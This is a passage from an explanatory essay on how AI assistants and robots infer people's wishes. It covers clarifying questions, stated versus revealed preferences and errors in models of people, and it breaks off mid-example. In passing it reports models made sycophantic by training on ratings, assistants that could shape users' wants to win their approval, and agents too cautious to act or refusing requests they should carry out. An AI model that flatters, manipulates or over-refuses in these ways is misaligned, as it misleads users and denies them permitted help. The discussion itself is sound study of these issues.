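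When Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide for themselves whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked one in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically asked about halfway through, which is too late to correct a wrong goal.

### Do assistants use the answers?

Asking a question is useful only if the assistant can use the reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from about 90% with complete instructions to 65% with split ones. The relative drop, averaged across models and tasks, was 39%.

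The models mainly became less consistent. Scores in their best conversations fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then stuck to it when new information arrived. Models designed to reason at length did no better, and even splitting an instruction into two turns caused problems.

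Asking is less useful when the agent may mishandle the answer. If the laptop user always answers correctly but her assistant mishandles one answer in six, asking is slightly worse than not asking.

Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces of the instructions in one message, as a list. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn helped much less, raising GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to only 65.3, compared with 93.0 for complete instructions. This may be because the model's own wrong attempts were still in the conversation. After getting an answer from the user, an assistant may do better to write out the whole task again and start over than to patch its earlier attempt.

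Newer studies still find the problem, though not in every model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most lost accuracy over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. With some search methods, consolidating the conversation eliminated the loss.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, but was lower throughout. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation itself may not explain the whole drop.

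### The cost of too much caution

An assistant that asks too often wastes its user's time. Wu and colleagues also tested the small model with instructions to ask questions but no special training. People took longer with it than with the trained model, and one complained that it asked the same things "over and over".

The trained model also asked too often in some settings. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 96%. If one question in ten is ambiguous, then for every thousand questions it would make about 37 more useful requests for clarification than GPT-4o and about 210 more needless ones. Using the laptop user's values, where a useful request saves 8 and a needless one loses 2, the extra requests would do more harm than good.

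Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. A user who has to approve every step may start clicking "yes" without reading, and once more than 16% of her answers are wrong, even the question about the folders isn't worth asking. Too much caution can also lead an agent to refuse requests it should carry out.

Robots can be too cautious to move. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass 20 people, each with a 2% chance of stepping into its path. The chance that nobody does is only 67%, so a robot that waits until it is 99% sure of a clear path will stand still for as long as the crowd is there. The calculation ignores that people usually make room for something moving slowly towards them. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe this kind of standstill as the Freezing Robot Problem, and add that people quickly learn they can step in front of a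 robot that always stops.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the same reasoning to traffic, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball's earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, so pedestrians could step out whenever it had room to brake.

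Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and being hit would be as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. The pedestrian should therefore wait if human drivers fail to stop one time in 10,000, but would gain by stepping out in front of every self-driving car if those fail one time in 10 million. Millard-Ball expected self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and suggested that cities might respond by adding fences and stricter enforcement, or by giving more streets to pedestrians.

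Later evidence supports parts of this argument. *Wait or cross* (2026) cites a survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they would be more willing to cross in risky situations in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers. The survey measured stated intent, and people may behave differently at the kerb.

Soni and Fox tested people's real behaviour around a small self-driving vehicle that did not always yield. At each moment when a collision was possible, the vehicle chose at random between slowing down and keeping its speed, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model. In principle, even a tiny chance that the vehicle won't yield can affect a pedestrian's choice. If yielding delays a pedestrian by 5 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing 10 million seconds, a one in two million chance that the vehicle will keep going makes yielding as attractive as pushing ahead.

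Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary streets because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. They also limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and had participants take unusually small steps. Participants behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, perhaps because they knew they would not really be hit.

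A person in the vehicle made three emergency stops during the experiment. The participants involved said they had been deliberately testing that person and would otherwise have been less aggressive. They had found that the person was the only part of the system that would always yield, and they took advantage of that.

Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco over one week. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler would step out, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. The software may not distinguish a pedestrian who is waiting for the car to stop from one who has decided not to cross. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes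 another Waymo car that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and reports that the company wants its cars to be assertive.

If robotaxis drive more assertively, stepping out in front of one on a whim becomes riskier, but pedestrians who are entitled to priority also lose it. Assertive driving also doesn't help when someone deliberately blocks the car. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026) relays a passenger's account, from *The New York Times*, of an incident in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a stopped Waymo and threatened the three people inside for about six minutes, and the car drove off only after he had moved far enough away. Stopping for a person in the road is right in almost every case, but a car also needs a way to get help or leave safely when someone uses that rule to trap its passengers.

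## When should what people say outweigh what they do?

A woman asks her assistant to book a 7 a.m. gym class for tomorrow, where she has promised to meet a friend. She has booked ten such classes this year and attended two. The assistant has to decide whether to book the class, whether to plan her morning around it, and how seriously to take the promise to her friend. Her words conflict with her record, and neither is the better guide to all three decisions.

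### What a choice reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy. If a shopper could afford either tea or coffee and bought tea, the purchase shows they prefer tea. Economists call this revealed preference. The approach suits software, which can record thousands of purchases and clicks without asking anyone anything. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, designers of recommendation systems often presume that whatever users are most likely to engage with is what they find most rewarding.

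Another economist, Amartya Sen, objected that a choice can reflect more than a ranking of the options. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple if the basket holds two but takes nothing if it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. Her choices look inconsistent only to an observer who ignores her manners. Sen also argued that people sometimes act on principle, knowing that they will be worse off, so their choices don't always show what would benefit them.

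What an action shows about a person's goal depends on what the person believes, can do and has to choose from. Suppose a man drives to work every day although there is a bus. He may prefer driving, or he may not know that a new bus route has cut the trip from an hour to 25 minutes. An assistant that concluded he likes driving might never mention the new route. The man may also have a bad knee that makes the walk to the stop painful. If his shift ends after the last bus, he would drive whatever he preferred, so his driving is no evidence of a preference.

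### How well do intentions predict behaviour?

In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured what they did. On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The average person who received an intervention was ahead of about 75% of those who did not in strength of intention, but ahead of only about 64% in behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites Sheeran's separate estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so.

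In a more recent meta-analysis, *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and also found a moderate correlation, 0.41, between intending to exercise and exercising. If half of the participants intended to exercise and half exercised, about 70% of those who intended to exercise would have done so, compared with 30% of the others. A stated intention would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, far below the 37.5 assumed for an indicator at the junction. *The Best Laid Plans* gives a somewhat higher estimate. It finds that intentions account for 20% to 40% of the variation in behaviour, while a correlation of 0.41 accounts for 17%.

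Some intentions are better evidence than others of what a person will do. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that strong intentions predict behaviour better and change less over time. *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity* describes six studies in which the link between intention and behaviour depended on how impulsive people were. Yang and colleagues found that planning, including planning for obstacles, helps people act on their intentions. A user who has packed her gym bag and arranged a lift is therefore more likely to exercise than one who says she ought to exercise more.

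A person's own record can be more informative than any of these averages. The woman has attended two of her ten classes, so her base rate is 20%. Booking an eleventh barely changes that estimate, because she also booked the eight she missed. Her promise to her friend is new evidence. If she is three times as likely to make such a promise before a class she will attend as before one she will miss, the chance that she goes rises to 43%.

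What people say is a better guide than what they have done when their circumstances have changed. Suppose a woman who rarely went to the gym has just started a job near it and says she will now go before work. Her attendance record comes from a time when the gym was an hour away.

### When more use means less benefit

Past behaviour can predict future behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what someone wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

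Their mathematical model treats a user as having two selves. The considered self weighs the value of continuing against other uses of the time. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

Suppose a woman is watching short videos. While she is interested, each is worth *v* to her considered self, and the time it takes is worth *W* elsewhere. After each video, the chance that her considered self still wants more is *q*. The chance that her impulsive self keeps her watching is *p*. On average,

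videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she would rather have stopped. If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five videos on average and gains 1 from each. Changing only p gives these results:

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching (p) | Average videos watched | Average benefit |
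|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the videos become harder to stop watching, a user watches more and benefits less. Once she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, she quits. If the service measured only viewing, its numbers would improve steadily until she suddenly left.

The service could also have reached eight videos by making them better. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.875, she watches eight on average and gains 8 instead of 2. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't show which change the service made.

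Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the service tries to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. They also show that gripping material can be good for users if it is valuable enough. But their model counts only benefits to the considered self, and someone who enjoyed an unplanned hour of comedy might reject that assumption about whose wishes matter.

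### A feed based on what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared behaviour with stated wishes on Twitter (now X). Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected about 20 tweets for each. Ten were the first that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on predictions of what the user would engage with. The others were the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

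Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm, so time spent was a poor measure of whether users wanted the political tweets they saw.

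Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person had said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced those attacks without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

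Nobody used the third feed. The researchers reordered a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with a feed based on their answers. It does show that what people say they want has its own biases.

### Do assistants learn more from choices or from words?

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants also made 13 new, similar choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's earlier choices and correctly predicted 74% of the new ones. Another received only the written instructions and correctly predicted 71%. The difference is less than half a question out of 13, but with only two past choices, Claude predicted as accurately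 as it did with the instructions.

People seem to have struggled to put their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI were about as useful as the choices. Choices worked better for half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the rest showed no difference. When participants were asked which the AI should use, they picked the one that worked better for them no more often than chance.

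The scoring favours people's choices over their stated rules, because the AI succeeds when it predicts what the person does. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average payment" but then miscalculates and picks the lower one. An AI that follows the rule loses a point, even though the person might prefer its choice.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in people's understanding of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of email scenarios and chose which email they would rather have an AI help draft. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important factor on average, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for one based on their behaviour and 58.9% for one that weighted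 every factor equally.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06 out of four. The choices were also hypothetical, because participants had no real email to send.

Specific requests can be a better guide to what people want than their general priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated answers from 21 language models. Their priorities were related to which models they rated highly, but revealed little about how they valued features such as length. But people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. The software used to identify these requests missed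 most of the indirect ones, so the finding applies mainly to explicit requests.

Personal information of any kind added little in that study. Without it, the model predicted which answer a person would prefer with 65.8% accuracy. Adding specific feedback from the person's other conversations, the most useful source, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Most people had held only about six conversations, and a longer history might help more.

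In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from the same pool after two years to try four language models without knowing which was which. After one reply from each, participants preferred a model trained partly on their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, one trained on everybody's ratings 28.5%, an untailored model 22.0%, and one with a written profile of them 17.7%. The last result is weak evidence against written preferences, because that model gave shorter replies and many of the profiles contained only facts such as age and employment.

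Training on ratings had the side effect of making the two models more sycophantic, as it did with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The two models also tried harder to form a relationship with the user, and participants tended to give higher ratings to replies with those traits.

Participants also cared about how an assistant learned about them. On a 0 to 100 acceptability scale, they gave an average of 74.2 to methods that use their explicit preferences and ratings, and 52.5 to methods that infer what they want from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. A small gain in accuracy may not justify a method that people find intrusive.

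### Prediction, instruction and promise

All these comparisons concern prediction. To predict well, an agent should use whichever source has the better record for this person and this kind of decision, or combine them as the CLIPS assistant did. A statement deserves no extra weight as a forecast, even when it is about the speaker, so the woman's assistant shouldn't assume that she will be at the gym at seven.

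If a user who has missed eight classes asks an AI assistant to book another, the assistant should book it. She is entitled to spend her own time and money on a class she may miss. The assistant can mention the missed classes, but it shouldn't treat them as a sign that she secretly wants to stay in bed.

If AI agents treated instructions only as evidence of preferences, people with a long record would find it very hard to change their habits. Suppose a man has ordered cigarettes every week for ten years and tells his AI shopping assistant to stop buying them. Judging by his record, he will probably want some next week. The assistant should stop anyway, because his instruction is a decision about what it may do for him, even if it doesn't accurately predict what he will want.

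The promise to her friend is different because she owes it to her friend to keep it. The assistant could remind her in the evening that her friend will be waiting, and help her cancel early if she changes her mind. Her poor record makes the reminder more useful, but it doesn't release her from the promise.

An oncoming driver's indicator is only evidence of what the driver will do, but a robotaxi passenger's request is an instruction. If a passenger who has gone to the office every weekday for a year asks for the station, the car should go to the station. It should also obey an officer whose hand signals go against the usual pattern of traffic. A driver who waves a pedestrian across has in effect promised to wait, and shouldn't set off just because the pedestrian is slower than expected.

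In the van sale, the seller's £9,200 minimum is an instruction, unlike the buyer's claimed limit. It applies even if she accepted £9,000 for her last three vans. The program may remind her of those sales, but it has no authority to lower her minimum.

Now suppose the program promises to hold the van for the buyer until Friday. On Thursday somebody else offers £200 more, and the first buyer's record suggests an 80% chance that he won't turn up. The program can ask him whether he still wants the van, but it can't sell the van to the other customer because of the prediction. It should have considered his record before making the promise, and perhaps asked for a deposit.

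An instruction has this authority only over the speaker's own affairs. The laptop user can tell the agent to delete her own photographs, but not pictures that her sister added to a shared album. If the woman at the gym told her assistant to book her friend into the class as well, the assistant would need the friend's agreement.

### Statements that flatter, mislead or go out of date

People often describe themselves as they would like to be. A user who says "I like documentaries" may watch comedies every night. If she asks for something she will enjoy this evening, her viewing history is probably the better guide. But if she says "Only suggest documentaries this month", she has given an instruction, and the assistant should follow it even if her history suggests that she will be bored. When the wording could mean either, the assistant can easily offer a mixed list or ask a short question.

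Statements can also be uninformed. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller had not thought to rule out. An instruction carries less weight when the speaker didn't foresee its consequences, so the agent should have mentioned the layover before paying.

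A more ambitious response is to act on what people would want if they were better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss as a partial solution. This can help when nobody is available to ask. But if the traveller can answer a message, an agent that buys a more expensive ticket without asking her has replaced her decision with a guess about it. She may be short of money and willing to sleep in an airport.

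Preferences about how an assistant should behave may change slowly. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written about AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views, although 47% edited it when given the chance. Other instructions expire within days. If a user asked for short answers in March but has wanted more detail after eight of the last ten, the assistant should ask whether she still wants short answers and offer to change the setting.

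It can be paternalistic to override what someone says because of how they behave, or to hold them to what they said when they behave otherwise. Either can mean interfering with their choices for their own good. Suppose the woman who watches videos tells her assistant at noon to lock the app at 11 p.m., then at 11.30 p.m. tells it to unlock the app. The later instruction normally takes priority because people can change their minds, but she gave the earlier one to restrain her later self. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the general problem that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and it is unclear which should have authority.

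The assistant could avoid much of the conflict by asking at noon how the lock should work. She might choose a ten-minute delay, which is long enough for an impulse to pass but leaves the decision with her. If she didn't specify, her view the next morning can serve as a tie-breaker. The assistant has good reason to suggest keeping the lock if she is glad on nine mornings out of ten that it held, and should suggest dropping it if she is usually annoyed.

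Her later approval is imperfect evidence, because she knows how she felt after a night with the lock but not how she would have felt without it. People also get used to what they have, and an assistant could win her approval by changing what she wants, for instance by praising early nights every morning. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish an assistant that respects people's wishes from one that shapes them. Her approval therefore counts for more if she has tried both arrangements and the assistant hasn't promoted either. The assistant can use her approval to help set the next night's default, but it may not ignore a clear instruction tonight in the hope that she will approve in the morning.

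### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't take a person's preferences as its ultimate target, whether it learns them from words or from behaviour. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a list of their choices leaves out the reasons for them. Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good, so an assistant that insisted on ranking them would be inventing a preference.

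Preferences also change, sometimes for reasons that give us no cause to favour the new ones. Drawing on Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people adapt their wishes to what is available to them. A worker who has never had a chance of promotion may say she doesn't want to be promoted and may never apply. Her words and behaviour agree, but both may reflect what she has learned to expect. An assistant that relied on either would not tell her about a suitable opening.

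They would instead judge an assistant by the standards of its role. They say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and respects the person's values and other people's interests. It would tell the worker about the opening and leave the decision to her. But it still has to learn each user's preferences, so it needs a way to weigh words against behaviour.

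An assistant's role can settle cases that the user's preferences leave open. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that personalised from those requests would give her the answers, while one that aimed to help her learn might give hints. Hints are part of what she asked for if she has signed up for a tutor, but withholding the answer would be presumptuous if she is using a general assistant to finish a form before a deadline.

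But somebody has to define the role, and the definition can bring back the paternalism that respect for instructions was meant to prevent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a person's values to take priority over their immediate requests, but leave the exact standards for society to decide. An assistant that has decided its user values her health could cite their principle to cancel her takeaway order. Until the standards are settled, letting the assistant raise a concern based on its view of her values is safer than letting it cancel the meal.

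## How can an agent cope with inconsistent people and a wrong model of them?

The woman who has missed eight of her ten early gym classes may want to exercise but struggle to get up, or she may prefer to stay in bed and book classes only because she feels she should. To help her, an assistant needs to know which is true, and it can't tell from her attendance record.

### Goals and errors can look the same

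Two explanations fit the record equally well:

- She wants to stay in bed, and she usually does what she wants.
- She wants to exercise, and she usually does the opposite of what she wants.

The second explanation reverses both her goal and the way she pursues it. The reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same attendance in every future week.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. Any goal can explain anything a person does, given a suitable assumption about how that person turns goals into actions. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even for an agent that already knows what the person would do in every situation.

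Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual advice when several fit equally well, fails here. Two reversals add almost nothing to the length of an explanation, so the second explanation above is about as simple as the first. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that she has no goals and follows a fixed routine, or that at each moment she does exactly what she wants. The explanation most people would give is longer because it has to describe the cold, dark mornings when her resolve fails. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, since the length of an explanation depends on the language used to express it.

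The ambiguity does no harm if an agent only needs to predict what someone will do. A self-driving car can stop for a pedestrian who always crosses at a certain corner without knowing whether he likes crossing there. The ambiguity matters to an assistant that has to decide how to help, because one explanation is a reason to set a louder alarm and the other is a reason to suggest cancelling the membership.

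Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs assumptions about people that no observation can supply. Humans make such assumptions all the time. Most people who heard the woman curse herself for oversleeping would agree that she had wanted to go. Even asking her depends on the assumption that she usually means what she says.

Some researchers build assumptions about particular kinds of error into the agent's model of the person. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains seemingly irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, so a man who checks his front door three times may have forgotten the first two checks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for people who are still learning, whose early choices are weaker evidence of what they want. Each approach helps only if the person makes the kind of error it assumes.

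### How much does a wrong model matter?

A wrong assumption about someone's errors can do more damage than the errors themselves. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward, unaware of another one further away. A program that models this short-sightedness can allow for it, but one that uses the noisy-rational model infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the other, or better. Across the simulated tests, using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

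In theory, an agent with a nearly correct model of a person can still infer a badly wrong goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still give an inferred goal with more than half the largest possible squared error. But the proof relies on a contrived person, whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the agent happens to observe.

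They then proved that the error stays bounded under a condition that rules out such people:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model

Here c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed goal moves away from the best one. Halving the model's average error also halves the limit on the error in the inferred goal. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more attractive never makes a person less likely to choose it over the alternatives. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

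In their experiments, better models of people gave better inferences. In one, a program had to infer the position of the landing pad from recordings of ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's error fell as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated the recorded players, and small flaws in the model did not appear to cause large mistakes. The test was easy because only a single number was unknown.

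Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure error on a scale where 0 means the inferred goal ranks all plans as the true goal does, 1 means it ranks them in the opposite order, and 0.5 means the two goals are nearly unrelated. They proved that any mistake, however small, about how much the person values the future or what the person's actions lead to can produce an error of about 0.5 or more.

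In an invented example, a man runs before work. The run costs him 80 points of effort today and brings him 100 points of wellbeing tomorrow. He values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's, so running is worth 90 − 80 = 10 points to him. An agent infers from how regularly he runs that running is worth 10 points, but it wrongly assumes that he values tomorrow's points at 89%. It might conclude that the effort costs him 79 points, which is nearly right. But it might also conclude that he gains 1,790 points of enjoyment from the run and loses 2,000 points of wellbeing the next day, because 1,790 − 0.89 × 2,000 is also 10. At his true rate of 90%, such a run would be worth −10 points, so an agent that believed this and later learned the true rate would try to stop him. If the agent had known the rate from the start, many explanations would still have fitted his behaviour, but all of them would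 have favoured running.

The second explanation is absurd, and the smaller the agent's error about the future, the larger the imaginary pleasures and pains have to be. A designer could rule out such extremes in advance, but Skalse and Abate point out that the designer would then have to be sure this didn't exclude the person's real goal.

The two papers partly answer different questions. Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if there is a single bad case, while Hong and colleagues' limit applies to the average. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between goals as a numerical difference. A very slight liking for tea and a very slight dislike of it are numerically close but lead to opposite choices. The objection is sound, but it doesn't account for the experimental results, in which improving the model kept helping. A designer can reasonably expect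 a better model to give better inferences, but this isn't guaranteed.

A wrong value of β, which sets how consistently people choose the better option, does much less harm than a wrong estimate of how much someone values the future. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong β leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the value of each option. An agent that doubles β will halve its estimates of value, which keeps them in the same order. Changing β did matter in the junction example, where it moved the chance of a turn from 90% to 10%, because the agent already had the base rate and an indicator to go on, and β determined how much the car's speed counted against them.

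### Widening predictions when a person is surprising

An agent can't list everything wrong with its model of a person, but it can notice when the model predicts badly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β for this, treating it as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behavior, whatever the reason, rather than as a trait of the person.

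Their program flies a small drone around someone walking through a room. It considers about ten possible values of β and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every step the person takes. It then predicts where the person could be over the next few seconds, giving more weight to the likelier values, and chooses a path with an estimated collision risk of no more than 1%.

A simplified version with invented numbers has only two possible values of β. If β is high, a person heading for the door steps straight towards it 98% of the time and sideways 2% of the time. If β is low, the split is 50–50. The program starts with a 90% probability that β is high, so it gives a sideways step a 7% chance. The person then steps sideways to avoid a puddle that the drone can't detect. A sideways step is 25 times as likely if β is low, so the probability that β is high falls to 26%, and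 the predicted chance of another sideways step rises to 37%. After a second sideways step, that chance rises to 49%. The drone now leaves more room on both sides, even though it still has no information about the puddle.

Fisac and colleagues also move the probabilities slowly back towards equal, so old surprises count for less and the program can regain confidence once the person behaves predictably again.

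They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying through the same space. They compared the version of the program that adjusted β with two that kept it fixed, one at a high value and one at a low value. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adjusting version usually kept further away from them than the other two did, and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, the three kept similar distances, but the adjusting version was several seconds faster.

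The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated drone, but real people might step aside or stop to stare at it. The total risk along a path can also exceed the 1% limit because, to save time, the program checks only the riskiest single moment and relies on frequent replanning to correct the error.

A single value of β may be too crude, because people are careful about some things and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might always hold it level but pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The robot should then learn a lot about how they want the cup tilted and almost nothing about how far from the laptop they want it kept. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to the human ratings that train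 language models, adjusting β for each piece of feedback.

### Allowing for a goal that isn't on the list

Lowering β makes an agent less sure of its predictions, but it doesn't reveal that the person wants something the agent has never considered. An agent that only compares goals it has already considered can grow confident in a wrong one.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and considers only two goals the person might have, "keep away from the laptop" and "stay low over the table". She pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep clear of her body. The robot gives that push a probability of 2% under the first goal and 1% under the second. Both goals explain the push badly, but it is twice as likely under the first, so each push doubles the odds in favour of that goal. If the robot started with even odds, after three pushes it is 89% sure that she is worried about the laptop.

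The robot can also consider a third option, "something else", with a starting probability of 5%. Under this option, it assumes she is equally likely to push in any of ten directions, so each has a probability of 10%. The probability of "something else" rises to 26% after one push, 68% after two, and 92% after three. The robot should then stop guessing and ask her, or let her guide the arm by hand.

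*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) combines this idea with the previous one. The method is designed to make the robot lower β and spread its belief evenly over all the goals on its list when none of them explains what a person did, instead of choosing the least bad one. Ma and colleagues' assistant did something similar in conversation when it included a person with no specified goal.

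The starting probability of "something else" is a matter of judgement. If it is too high, the agent gives up on people who are merely clumsy, and if it is zero, no evidence can raise it.

### Keeping a record of who is reliable

An agent that deals with the same person repeatedly can also learn how far to trust what they say. Suppose a trade buyer has made 20 claims that the van seller's program could later check, such as "I'll collect it on Tuesday". Eighteen were true and two were false. If the program initially considers every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, its estimate is

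(true claims + 1) ÷ (all claims + 2) = 19 ÷ 22, or 86%

The added numbers keep the estimate from moving too far on little evidence. With no record the estimate is 50%, and after a single true claim it is 67%, not 100%. Even after 20 claims, the buyer's true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If the program has records of other buyers, it should start from those instead of a uniform prior.

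This method works for people whose mistakes are roughly random, but a strategic person can defeat it. Suppose another buyer tells the truth 20 times about collection days, which raises the estimate to 21 ÷ 22, or 95%. The buyer then says, "I've just sent the payment, so please release the van." The seller would make £500 on an honest sale and lose £9,200 if the claim is false. At 95%, releasing the van has an expected gain of about £60, so the program releases it, and the buyer disappears. If each lie about a collection day would have been worth £10, the buyer gave up £200 to steal the van. The program would have refused the honest but careless buyer with two false claims, because at 86% releasing the van has an expected loss of more than £800.

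The program's arithmetic was correct, but it used the wrong evidence. Honest buyers and patient thieves both tell the truth about collection days, so the 20 true claims had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and did not help the program tell which kind of buyer this was.

The program should keep separate records according to what the buyer would gain from a lie, as in this invented example for a single buyer:

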